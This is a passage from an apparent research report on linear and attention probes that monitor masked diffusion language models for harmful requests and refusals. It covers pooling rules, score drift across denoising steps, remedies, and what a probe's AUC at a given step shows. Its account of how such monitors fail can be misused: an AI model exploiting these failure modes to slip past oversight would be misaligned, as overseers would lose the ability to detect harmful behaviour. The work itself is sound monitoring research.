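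Region means let the probe weight parts of the sequence differently. Chiu and Liu used four regions, which gives the probe four times as many weights to fit as a single mean. Fixed boundaries also work poorly when the signal's position varies between answers, for example if a harmful instruction comes at the start of one answer and after a long introduction in another.

### The mixture effect

A response mean can change during generation even if no individual activation does. Of $n$ response positions, $rn$ are revealed and $(1-r)n$ are masked. Splitting the sum into these two groups and dividing by $n$ gives

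$$\text{response mean} = (1-r)\,M_t + r\,V_t.$$

As the sampler reveals words, the weight shifts from the masked mean to the revealed mean. If $r$ rises to $r'$ by the next step, the response mean changes by

$$(1-r')(M_{t+1}-M_t) + r'(V_{t+1}-V_t) + (r'-r)(V_t-M_t).$$

The last term is the mixture effect. It disappears only if the two groups have the same average or no new words appear.

Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average at masked positions and 2 at revealed ones, and a harmful request adds 0.5 to both. At $r = 0.25$, the response mean is 0.5 for harmless requests and 1.0 for harmful ones, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. At $r = 0.5$, the means are 1.0 and 1.5, so the same threshold flags both. The score rises over time for both kinds of request, which could be misread as the model gradually recognising harm.

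A separate threshold for each step solves the problem if every request has the same $r$ at that step, but with LLaDA 2.0's confidence rule, $r$ varies between requests. At the average rates reported for its larger version, four passes would reveal about 81% of a 32-word block of code, but only 18% of a block in the instruction-following test. In the example, a harmless coding request would then score 1.6 and a harmful instruction-following request 0.9, so the probe would rank the harmless request above the harmful one.

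The effect can also make a probe look better than it is. A model that answers harmful requests with a stock refusal may reveal the predictable words quickly. Then $r$ alone would help separate harmful from harmless requests, so the probe could have a high AUC even if the activations contained no other information about harm.

Keeping $M_t$ and $V_t$ separate removes the changing weights. Throughout the example, harmless requests score 0 on the masked mean and 2 on the revealed mean, while harmful requests score 0.5 and 2.5. The probe can use either mean or both, with a fixed weight for each.

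A monitor has to group positions as masked or revealed according to the text that entered the forward pass. If it uses the text after the pass has selected new words, it will include activations computed from masks in the mean for revealed positions. *MDLMPE* (2026), a paper on position encoding, builds the kind of record a monitor needs: it marks positions as masked or revealed based on the actual model input, not the nominal step, and leaves out padding.

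The revealed mean is undefined at step 0, and the masked mean is undefined once the text is complete. Substituting zeros would give the probe an artificial signal of the step, so a masked-only probe is better at step 0. The revealed mean is also noisy in early steps. With 4 of 128 positions revealed, if the noise at each position is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the revealed mean has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.09 for the masked mean.

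Averaging masked and revealed positions separately does not remove every effect of denoising progress. When the sampler reveals the most confident predictions first, the positions still masked are increasingly the difficult ones. Activations at those positions also change as more context appears. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averaged LLaDA's activations over masked positions only and used a linear probe to predict major translation errors. The errors were easier to predict when little of the text was masked than when most of it was. Because the probe used no revealed positions, the difference must come from the masked activations themselves or from which positions, and how many, were averaged.

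Averaging the prompt and response together, as Liu and colleagues do in D²-Monitor, reduces the mixture effect but does not remove it. With 100 prompt positions and 128 response positions, the effect is 56% as large as when averaging the response alone. This percentage depends on prompt length, so differences in prompt length add variation between requests.

### The maximum score

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but each added position increases the chance that noise produces a high score. With 128 independent noise scores, a threshold of 3.35 gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless responses. In the dilution example, where four positions shift by 1, the maximum catches only 8% of the positive cases, while a mean over all 128 positions catches 10% at the same false-alarm rate. If a single position shifts by 4 instead, the mean still catches 10%, but the maximum catches 75%.

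The threshold also depends on the length of the response. With 512 positions, the same threshold of 3.35 would give a false-alarm rate of 19% instead of 5%.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule for left-to-right models. Its classifier scores every generated token for elements such as making a threat, and counts an element as present if any token in a window, usually the whole conversation, shows it. An alarm can require a combination of elements, such as writing content for the user and telling someone to click a link. If two elements each had a false-alarm rate of 19% and their errors were independent, requiring both would reduce the rate to 3.6%.

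This approach also shows which tokens triggered the monitor. In LLaDA, it could flag a masked position before the model fills it in. But because attention is bidirectional, a high score at that position could come from content elsewhere in the text.

Denoising progress also affects the maximum score. If revealed positions score 2 points higher on average, as in the mixture example, the highest score will usually come from a revealed position and will tend to rise as more words appear. Standardising the scores separately for masked and revealed positions removes this advantage.

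### Learned attention weights

An attention probe learns which positions to use. It has a vector $q$ that determines the weights and a vector $v$ that supplies the scores:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(v \cdot h_i).$$

This is useful when the relevant position varies but the probe can identify it from its activation. McKenzie and colleagues also tested softmax pooling, a simpler version that sets the weights using the probe's scores. Dividing the scores by a large constant before computing the weights gives a result close to the mean, while dividing by a small one gives a result close to the maximum. The attention probe did best overall in their comparison, but its lead over softmax and the mean was small.

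The weights can also go to the wrong words. In one of their examples, $v$ gave a high score to the word "jammer", but $q$ put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. Dilution also remained a problem, because the score could fall when a request for instructions on harassing people followed one for a Barcelona itinerary.

Long texts are difficult even for an attention probe because, under this formula, the weight on a relevant position shrinks as the number of positions grows. If $q \cdot h$ is higher by 4 at the one relevant position than everywhere else, that position receives 30% of the weight among 128 positions, 10% among 512 and 0.006% among 900,000.

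Changing the mix of masked and revealed positions also changes the total attention weight on each group. If each revealed position gets three times the weight of a masked one, revealed positions together hold half the weight at $r = 0.25$ and three quarters at $r = 0.5$. A probe can avoid this by pooling each group separately, with attention weights that add up to 1 within the group, and then combining the two results with fixed weights.

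### What carries over from Gemini's probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested pooling rules for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and set every threshold using data without long prompts. The long harmful test prompts contained an attack request hidden in a large amount of ordinary code, and the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

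| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows, then the maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The window rule computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. On long prompts, it performed almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, which took 22 times the resources to train. Ordinary attention did well when training and test data came from the same source. On a set of public classification tasks, its median AUC was about 0.03 higher than logistic regression's. Some of that gain may come from the small neural network that processes each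 activation before the attention step.

These results apply most directly to prompt positions, because Kramár and colleagues monitored only user inputs. Averaging over a long prompt in LLaDA would also dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. A response of 128 positions is far shorter, so averaging over it should cause less dilution, and the extreme miss rates on Gemini are a poor guide to how well it would work.

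Window pooling on a diffusion response requires standardising the scores of masked and revealed positions separately. LLaDA usually reveals words close to those it has just revealed, so at a given step one window of ten positions may be almost entirely revealed and another almost entirely masked. Without separate standardisation, the highest-scoring window could simply be the one with the most revealed words.

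The choice of pooling method also depends on how much labelled data is available. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling was the strongest method with few training examples, while attention and softmax pooling needed more data to reach their best results. With only a few hundred labelled diffusion runs, separate means over masked and revealed positions are a reasonable starting point. An attention probe should replace them only if it performs better on held-out requests.

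## The model's internal signal of denoising progress

LLaDA and Dream receive only the partly filled text, with no step number. The share of masks in that text indicates how far along the response is, and attention could easily extract it. An attention head that attended evenly to the response, with a value of 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, would output exactly this share, $1-r$. Rulli and colleagues found that the activations of both models carry a signal of $r$, but they did not identify the mechanism. A monitor that applies one probe at every step can pick up this signal along with the behaviour of interest.

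### Predicting progress from a single activation

Rulli and colleagues studied Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. For each layer, they trained a small neural network to predict $r$ from the activation at a single position alone. Each network had five blocks of up to about 2,000 units and an output between 0 and 1. They used 300 examples for training and 100 for validation, varying the response length and the number of steps.

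They measured accuracy by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of } r},$$

which is 0 for a network that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. $R^2$ stayed above 0.5 at every layer of LLaDA, with slightly lower values in the earliest and latest layers. Dream showed a similar pattern. If $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an $R^2$ of 0.5 means a typical error of 0.20. In the weakest layers, a single activation can therefore distinguish the start of a run from the end, but not step 14 of 32 from step 18.

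Masked positions gave slightly better predictions than positions that held a word. Both worked well, so restricting a monitor to one kind of position does not remove the signal from its input.

Linear probes could also predict $r$ in the early and middle layers, but their accuracy fell faster than the neural networks' accuracy, and in the final layers they did no better than guessing the average. In LLaDA, linear probes trained only on positions that held a word did noticeably worse than the others, while in Dream the choice of positions made little difference. In much of the deeper half of each model, the neural networks recovered far more of the signal, which suggests that it was still present in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

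Pooling scores across positions can make a linear monitor on a deep layer sensitive to denoising progress, even if progress has little effect on the score at each position. Suppose that progress shifts a probe's score by 0.3 over a whole run, while the score at each position has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Progress then explains less than 1% of the variance at a single position. If the monitor averages 128 positions with independent noise, progress explains 49% of the variance of the average. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between positions, progress explains 7%.

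### The path of the average activation

Averaging over many responses removes what is specific to each one and leaves what they have in common at a given stage. Rulli and colleagues divided progress into 100 bins and averaged the activations at all response positions in each bin, which gave 100 vectors per layer. They fed these vectors to the networks they had already trained on single activations. The predictions correlated with the bin number at 0.976 in LLaDA and 0.962 in Dream.

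Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In most of LLaDA's layers, a single direction accounted for over 90% of the variation among the 100 vectors. When plotted along the top two directions, the vectors lie close to a parabola, ordered by denoising progress.

In Dream, the vectors for the very start and very end of denoising lie far from the rest of the curve, so a correction for step 0 should come from step-0 activations, not from an extrapolation of later ones. The curve's direction also varies by layer, so an engineer who moves a monitor to another layer may have to estimate the curve again. In LLaDA, the direction is similar across most layers, but the last layer's is nearly orthogonal to the others. Dream's layers fall into three groups (1 to 6, 7 to 20 and 21 to 27), and the directions are less similar between groups than within them.

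Each vector averages masked and revealed positions together, so some of the movement must come from the mixture effect. That effect alone would move the vectors in a straight line from the masked average to the revealed one. It cannot explain all the movement, because networks trained only on masked positions also predicted $r$. Averaging the two kinds of position separately, much as Wang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each, would show how much movement remains.

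### What happens when the signal changes

To test whether the models use the signal, Rulli and colleagues altered it during generation. At every position, they subtracted the average vector for the current progress and added the average vector for a different target progress. Shifts towards later progress made the model's predictions more confident and lowered their entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary. Shifts towards earlier progress had the opposite effect. Random shifts of the same size changed the predictions about half as much and produced no consistent trend. Restricting the shift to the top two directions of the curve gave nearly the same result.

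Shifts in late layers, such as layer 29 in LLaDA and layer 25 in Dream, had the strongest effects. Shifts in shallow layers had little more effect than random shifts. After a shift at layer 6 of LLaDA, the progress estimates mostly returned to normal by the last layers, so the model seems to recompute the signal in later layers. This recovery was weaker in the early denoising steps and when the target was a complete text.

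Dream's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 23.1% when the target was a complete text. In many of its wrong answers, the model placed an end-of-text symbol near the beginning and then filled the rest of the response with more of them. LLaDA's accuracy stayed between 81.0% and 84.1% for all targets, compared with 84.3% normally. Rulli and colleagues suggest that, besides tracking progress, the signal carries information about which words are likely as the text fills in.

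The mixture effect makes it somewhat unclear what the intervention changed. Shifting a masked position's activation towards later progress also moves it towards the average for revealed positions, which might raise confidence by itself. In either case, a monitor that removes the progress signal should do so on a copy of the activations, because the model's own predictions depend on that signal.

### Why a fixed probe's score drifts

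Take an activation averaged over positions, for a request with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). It can be written as

$$h_t = \mu_t + y\,b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average harmless activation at step $t$, $b$ is what a harmful request adds, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, meaning all other differences between requests. A probe with weights $w$ gives the score

$$w \cdot h_t = w \cdot \mu_t + y\,(w \cdot b) + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

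From step $s$ to step $t$, the average score of both classes moves by $w \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_s)$. This drift is zero only if $w$ is orthogonal to $\mu_t - \mu_s$. Since the averages lie near a curve in two dimensions, avoiding drift at every step puts only about two constraints on the 4,096 weights of a LLaDA probe, so many probes have almost no drift. But fitting a probe at a single step doesn't favor these probes, because activations from one step contain no drift.

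In the following example, a run has five steps, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1 at each step. At step 0, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful requests score 2. Both averages rise by 1 per step. Across all five steps, harmless requests average 2 and harmful requests average 4, so the engineer sets a single threshold halfway between them, at 3.

| Step | $r$ | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUC | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
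|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 0.92 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0.92 | 99.9% | 84% |

The classes are equally easy to separate at every step. Separate thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the successive steps would catch 84% of harmful requests and flag 16% of harmless ones at each step, but the shared threshold achieves these rates only at step 2. It misses most harmful requests at the start and flags most harmless ones at the end. A single AUC computed over the scores from all steps would reveal the problem, since it falls to 0.79, but a plot of AUC by step would not.

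Combining steps can also hide the drift. If a request's noise stays the same throughout the run, its score rises by exactly 1 per step, and a majority vote over the five steps always gives the same result as step 2 alone. A monitor that stopped the run at the first positive reading would stop 84% of harmless requests.

This complicates the evidence from Liu and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on activations averaged over all steps. They compared the probe's performance on that average with a majority vote over its classifications of individual steps. Across two datasets and four LLaDA models, the vote lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 1.2 points. One set of weights can evidently work across a run, and D²-Monitor also kept its lead with other step counts. The vote might still have masked errors at individual steps. Liu and colleagues also averaged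 over prompt positions, which probably reduces the drift, since prompt activations change less between steps.

D²-Monitor treats small margins as a sign that a request is hard to classify, but drift can also produce them. In the example, the average harmful request is exactly at the threshold at step 1, and the average harmless request is there at step 3. Liu and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why some requests stay near the threshold. They find that these requests are disproportionately adversarial, so drift common to all requests is unlikely to be the full explanation.

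In LLaDA 2.0, block attention keeps activations at prompt positions fixed, so a probe there has no drift to correct unless those positions share a block with part of the response. Rulli and colleagues did not test block models, and it is unknown whether the same signal appears in the current block.

### Correcting the drift

To compare remedies, suppose the scores in the example come from two channels with independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful request raises both channels by 1.41, and channel A also rises by 1.41 at every step. A probe that weights both channels equally, scaled so that its noise also has a standard deviation of 1, gives the scores in the table above. The next table shows what each remedy would achieve with unlimited training data. It gives the drift from step 0 to step 4 as a multiple of the gap between the class averages.

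| Remedy | AUC at each step | Drift | Monitor needs the step or $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 2 | no |
| A probe per step | 0.92 | 0 | yes |
| Normalisation per step | 0.92 | 0 | yes |
| Progress as an input | 0.92 | 0 | yes |
| One probe trained on all steps | 0.88 | 0.67 | no |
| Drift direction removed | 0.84 | 0 | no |

Remedies that use the step or $r$ lose no information here, and the sampler always has the exact values of both. The other two remedies must discard some of the information in channel A.

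**A probe per step** is the most flexible choice, because it still works if the behaviour's direction $b$ changes during the run. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), which studies image diffusion, fits a separate normalisation and logistic regression for every combination of layer and step. One probe per step for a 32-step LLaDA run takes 131,072 weights, which need little storage. But that is a lot to fit when each probe can be trained on only one activation per labelled run. Step 20 of 32 also has no exact counterpart in a 64-step run, or under a confidence rule that reveals a varying number of words per step. Fitting a probe for each range of $r$ is more practical, though scores from separate probes still need a common scale before a monitor can average them.

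A shared probe has more activations to learn from, but the advantage is smaller than it looks because activations from the same run contain much of the same information. With 300 runs of 32 steps, the probe has 9,600 activations from only 300 requests. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) sampled every tenth step of an image model and found that a linear prediction from one sampled step still explained 67% of the variance at the next.

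**Normalisation per step** standardises each channel at each step, using only that step's average and standard deviation. It needs a set of typical runs but no labels. For a probe whose weights are fixed, subtracting the average gives the same decisions as moving the threshold at each step, so the engineer can store 32 thresholds instead. With 100 runs, the average score at a step has a standard error of a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. Yeung and colleagues normalised every step separately. Liu and colleagues did so only for probes that read a single step. For their other probes, they used one set of statistics for all steps, which leaves the drift in place.

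Normalisation cannot correct a change in $b$. Zhou and colleagues measured such changes in MDLM by grouping activations into five levels of masking and computing an effect size for how well each feature separated two classes of text. For the 20 strongest features in each layer, the effect size varied by a median of 14% to 22% between levels, somewhat more than the figure of under 15% in their summary of the same analysis. One sentiment feature had an effect size of 0.007 in nearly complete text and 0.170 in heavily masked text. About three quarters of topic features instead weakened as more of the text was masked. A shared probe will probably work despite typical variation of this size, unless it relies on a few features that work only at one end of the run.

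**Progress as an input** means giving the probe $r$ alongside the activation. In the example, a weight of −5 on $r$ cancels the drift. A curved drift would also need a term such as $r^2$. Work on image models often goes further and rescales each channel according to the step, as in the method TIDE, described in *SharedSAE* (2026). *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same when training small networks to imitate part of an image model. Without the step, the networks for the model's text part made twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

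LLaDA may need less adjustment than these models, which receive the step as an input and can change their internal format accordingly. MDLM also receives its masking level. Zhou and colleagues found that the logit lens matched at most about 8% of MDLM's final words without that level, and 87% with it. The ordinary lens reached 100% in LLaDA, which receives no such input.

Rulli and colleagues conclude that a probe does not need a separate step input, because the activations already contain the information. This is reasonable for a neural-network probe, but a linear probe can use the signal only to raise or lower its score. It could therefore cancel a steady drift but could not apply different weights at different steps. In the last layers, it may be unable to read the signal. Supplying the exact value of $r$ takes no extra computation and is safer, as long as $r$ does not itself reveal the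 label, as it might if refusals fill in quickly.

**One probe trained on all steps** can learn to rely less on channels that drift, depending on how it is fitted. The difference of class means doesn't do this, because both classes drift equally and the subtraction cancels the drift. In the example, it still weights the two channels equally. A linear discriminant divides by the variance within each class, and pooling the steps raises that variance from 1 to 5 in channel A. It therefore gives channel A a fifth of the weight of channel B, which reduces the AUC to 0.88 and the drift to 0.67 of the class gap. Logistic regression should make a similar trade-off.

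Zhou and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text masked at random rates, so each training example needs one pass instead of a full run. But the sampler tends to reveal words predicted with high confidence and, in LLaDA, words near those already revealed. Random masking therefore matches a real run in the number of masks but not in their placement. Changing the training data also cannot add information absent from the activations. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, heavily masked text was harder to decode, even with nonlinear probes.

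### When progress and behaviour are correlated

The last remedy removes the part of each activation that lies along the drift. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the monitor uses

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Because the curve bends, an engineer would probably remove two directions. Removing even two of 4,096 dimensions can weaken the monitor, depending on how much of the behaviour's signal lies in them. In the example, channel A carried half of the useful information, and removing it lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84.

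Response length is one reason to expect such an overlap. *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (Rossi, Cirò and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the length of an answer can be estimated from a diffusion model's representation of the prompt. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that, when asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model predicted padding with near certainty at every position beyond 55 after the first step. The final answer had 50 tokens. Refusals are often short, so a monitor that predicts refusal at step 0 can use this early forecast of padding. Dream produced many end-of-text symbols after a shift towards complete text, which suggests that the progress direction carries some of the same information. Removing that direction could therefore make refusals harder to predict.

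Correlation can also spoil the estimate of the drift itself. A short refusal may reach a high $r$ within a few passes, because padding fills most of the response, and then spend its remaining passes there. Suppose harmful requests supply 20% of the activations at low progress and 80% at high progress. The difference between the two averages is then

$$(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}) + 0.6\,b.$$

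If the true drift has length 3 and $b$ is perpendicular to it with length 2, removing the true drift direction would eliminate the drift and keep the full class gap of 2. Removing the estimated direction instead would reduce the gap to 1.86 and leave a drift of 1.1.

Normalising separately within each range of $r$ has the same weakness. With a class gap of 2, it subtracts 0.4 too much at low progress and 1.6 too much at high progress. The gap between harmful requests at high progress and harmless ones at low progress, which make up most of the cases, therefore shrinks from 2 to 0.8. The engineer can preserve the gap by averaging each class separately at every level of progress and subtracting the midpoint of the two averages, but this requires labelled runs of both classes at every level. It also does not help if $b$ truly overlaps with the drift.

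An engineer can roughly estimate how much a probe might rely on length by testing how well length alone predicts the label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, prompt length predicted with an AUC of 0.657 whether a left-to-right model's code would pass its tests, while the probe reached 0.881, so length cannot account for all of the probe's performance. For a refusal monitor on LLaDA, response length could account for more, because refusals are often short. If the monitor often mistakes short harmless answers, such as "It opens at nine on weekdays", for refusals, it is relying on length, and removing the progress direction may be worth a lower AUC.

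## What it means for a behaviour to become readable at a given step

Suppose LLaDA receives a borderline request, and a probe at step 4 predicts with an AUC of 0.9 whether the answer will be a refusal. A reader could take this result as support for any of four claims:

1. The outcome is already determined.
2. The current state of the run predicts the outcome.
3. A linear probe can read that prediction from an activation.
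4. The model uses what the probe reads.

None of the last three follows from the one before it. For example, software often fixes a random seed before step 0, so the prompt and the seed determine the whole response. But the partly filled text at step 4 contains no information about the sampler's random draws for later steps, so someone with only the text may still be unable to predict the outcome.

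A state can also predict the outcome even when no linear probe can read the outcome from it. For example, an activation might have two components, each equal to 1 or −1, and the answer might be a refusal whenever their signs agree. Refusals then sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and other answers at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activation predicts the outcome perfectly, but every weighted sum of its components has an AUC of 0.5 because each group's scores are spread symmetrically around zero.

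Diffusion models that plan routes for self-driving cars show a similar pattern. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) generated 16 candidate routes per traffic scene and used probes to pick the best one early. For the planner Alpamayo with one camera, a random pick missed the recorded route by 3.76 metres on average. A linear probe on the initial random noise did no better (3.79), but a small neural network on the same noise cut the error to 3.26, so the noise already held useful information that the linear probe could not extract. After one denoising pass, a linear probe on the planner's activations cut the error to 3.09.

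A successful probe does not show that the model uses the signal. Later layers may not use the activation direction that the probe reads, or the probe may be detecting a by-product of the behaviour, such as an early prediction that the answer will be short. To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers need to change the signal and observe the output, as Rulli and colleagues did for denoising progress.

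Changing the text is a less specific test. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) re-masked 20% of the predicted words at various points in a 32-step LLaDA run. Re-masking did the most damage about halfway through, even though linear probes for parts of speech were almost as accurate at the start as at the end. The experiment shows which steps matter most to the result, but not which activation directions the model uses.

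### How the chance of a behaviour moves during a run

Let $Y$ be 1 if the finished response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Let $S_t$ be the state entering step $t$, and let

$$p_t = P(Y = 1 \mid S_t)$$

be the chance of the behaviour given that state. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) defines a state as the partly revealed text plus whatever information the decoder needs for its next transition. Here the state also includes the prompt. In LLaDA's basic scheme, the decoder needs little more than the step number and the current block. With caching, it also needs the stored keys and values, since they affect the next predictions.

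If the state is complete in this sense, the next state depends only on the current one and on new random draws. A process with this property is a Markov chain, and *BlockBatch* (2026) describes masked diffusion decoding in these terms. Averaging over the possible next states gives

$$p_t = \sum_s P(S_{t+1} = s \mid S_t)\, P(Y = 1 \mid S_{t+1} = s) = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid S_t\,].$$

The chance of refusal given the current state is a martingale, which means that its expected value at the next step equals its current value. It can still rise or fall at any step, but if it could rise from 0.5 to 0.9, it must also have some chance of falling.

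The current state can affect the final output only through the next state. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, therefore gives

$$I(S_t; Y) \le I(S_{t+1}; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing the state. The best possible AUC cannot fall either. Someone who knows $S_{t+1}$ could draw a plausible earlier state at random and apply the best predictor for step $t$ to it. On average, this would work as well as having the real earlier state.

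In the following example, the model answers the same request many times with random sampling and refuses in half of the runs. The first pass reveals either "Sorry" or "Sure", with equal probability. The chance of refusal is 0.9 after "Sorry" and 0.1 after "Sure". In the second pass, the sampler masks the opening word again in one run out of five, which returns the chance of refusal to 0.5. In the other runs, the second pass makes refusal certain after "Sorry" and rules it out after "Sure".

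| State entering | Chance of refusal | Share of runs | Best AUC | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Step 1 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 50% each | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| Step 2 | 1, 0.5 or 0 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.98 | 0.80 bits |

At step 1, the state is "Sorry" in 90% of runs that end in a refusal and "Sure" in 90% of the other runs. If we pick one run of each kind at random, the refusal run's state gives the higher chance of refusal with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The two runs tie with probability 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUC is $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$.

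Remasking makes some runs less predictable. In the example, a fifth of the runs go back to even odds at step 2. But the figure of 0.9 at step 1 already includes this possibility, and the other runs together gain more certainty than these lose. Information about the final output therefore never falls on average, though it can fall in a single run.

The inequality applies to the complete state and the final output, but not to a single position, whose activation is only part of the state, or to intermediate drafts. For example, a word may be easy to predict at step 3 but impossible to recover at step 10 because the sampler has since erased it.

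### Deterministic decoding

When the sampler makes no random choices, the prompt and settings fix the response, so $p_t$ is 0 or 1 throughout and the best possible AUC over a set of prompts is 1 at every step. Later states contain no more information about the outcome than the prompt did. If a probe's AUC rises from 0.7 to 0.85 between steps, the model's computation has only made the outcome easier for the probe to read.

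With random sampling, AUC can rise because the outcome has become easier to read or because random draws have settled something that was still undecided. When Zhang and colleagues tested another planner, ReCogDrive, with new noise at every step, selecting at the last pass instead of the first raised a driving score by 0.36 points. Without the added noise, the gain was 0.06 points and could have been chance. The larger gain with noise may reflect the effect of random draws, but as they point out, turning off the noise also changed the candidate routes, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

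### Why a linear probe can get worse

The information in the state cannot decrease, but a model can change how it encodes it. Suppose that at step 3 one component of an activation is 1 for refusals and −1 for other answers, so a linear probe has an AUC of 1. At step 4 the model encodes the same fact as whether two signs agree, as in the earlier example. The probe's AUC drops to 0.5, though a small neural network could still read the outcome perfectly.

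Actual declines are smaller. In Chiu and Liu's experiments on LLaDA, the AUC for predicting whether code would work peaked at step 64 of 128. With four cameras, a probe on Alpamayo picked better routes after the first pass than after the last. LLaDA's late declines could occur because training applies no loss at revealed positions, so nothing pushes the model to keep a summary of the answer there.

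A probe's AUC curve does not show when the outcome became fixed. The AUC may rise because the activations encode the outcome in a different format, and it may fall without the outcome becoming less certain.

### Finishing many samples from one state

A direct way to estimate $p_t$ is to save the state at step $t$, finish the response many times with new random draws, and calculate the share of finished responses that show the behaviour. With 100 continuations and a true $p_t$ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. The saved state must include any cached keys and values, and the continuations must use the same reveal rule and temperature as the original run.

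Researchers who train diffusion models by reinforcement learning already use this method for another purpose. *ForkGRPO* (2026) samples several continuations from intermediate states and uses their final rewards to estimate the value of each state. If the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, that value is $p_t$.

Repeating the procedure for many states at the same step gives the best AUC that any predictor could reach there. If $\bar p$ is the average chance over all the states, and $p$ and $p'$ are the chances for two states picked at random, then

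$$\text{best AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p - p'|}{4\,\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}.$$

In the example, two randomly chosen states at step 1 differ by 0.8 half the time and by 0 otherwise, so they differ by 0.4 on average. The formula gives $0.5 + 0.4/1 = 0.90$, as before.

This ceiling helps interpret a weak probe. If a probe has an AUC of 0.58 and the ceiling at that step is 0.60, the probe extracts nearly all the available information. If the ceiling is 0.95, the state contains far more information than the probe can extract, and another layer, another position or a nonlinear probe might do better.

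Too few continuations make the ceiling look higher than it is, because chance differences between the estimates look like real differences between states. If every state has a true chance of 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.50, but the formula would give about 0.68 with 10 continuations per state and 0.56 with 100. A researcher can check this by using half of the continuations to rank the states and the other half as the outcomes. That estimate tends to be too low because the ranking is noisy, so the true ceiling probably lies between the two estimates.

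The method is expensive. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026), which branches halfway through a run for training, gives the cost of one group of branches. For $K$ continuations from a point a fraction $f$ of the way through an $N$-step run, the cost is

$$N\,[\,f + K(1 - f)\,]$$

passes of the model. For 100 continuations from the middle of a 32-step run, this comes to 1,616 passes. Doing the same for 200 states takes as much computation as 10,100 complete responses. That is affordable as a one-off experiment but not in a monitor that has to run on every request.

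Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use a substitute that needs no further passes through the model. They fill all the remaining masks at once, drawing each word independently from the probabilities that the model has already computed. The words may therefore not fit together. In the library example, such a fill could produce "It opens at nine every weekdays". The share of these fills that show a behaviour may differ from the share among normally completed responses, especially early in a run.

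In such an experiment, states from the same prompt are not independent. *SetCommit* (2026), which compares rules for choosing which words to reveal, branched from four points in 32-step runs on 240 GSM8K prompts, giving 960 states per rule. It kept the four states from each prompt together when estimating uncertainty for the combined results. Treating all 960 states as independent could make the results look more precise than they are.

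Under deterministic decoding, all continuations are identical, so this method reveals nothing. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) describes an alternative for image models that works even then, which is to add noise to a finished sample and denoise it again. For text, this would mean masking random positions of a finished response and regenerating them. Because random masking leaves different words visible than LLaDA's confidence rule does, the result might be weak evidence about the states in a normal run.

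### Critical windows

Image models often settle a feature, such as the class of the object or the background colour, within a narrow part of the denoising process, which Li and Chen call a critical window. Their proof explaining these windows covers only Gaussian noise and data that form a mixture of single-peaked clusters. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extends the result to many other ways of generating data, including left-to-right text generation and random masking.

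Their theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Consider polite refusals, refusals of every kind, and all other answers. Someone takes polite refusals, masks a share $m$ of their words and lets the model regenerate them. Suppose that at this masking rate:

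- masked polite refusals are within $\varepsilon$ of masked refusals in general, and
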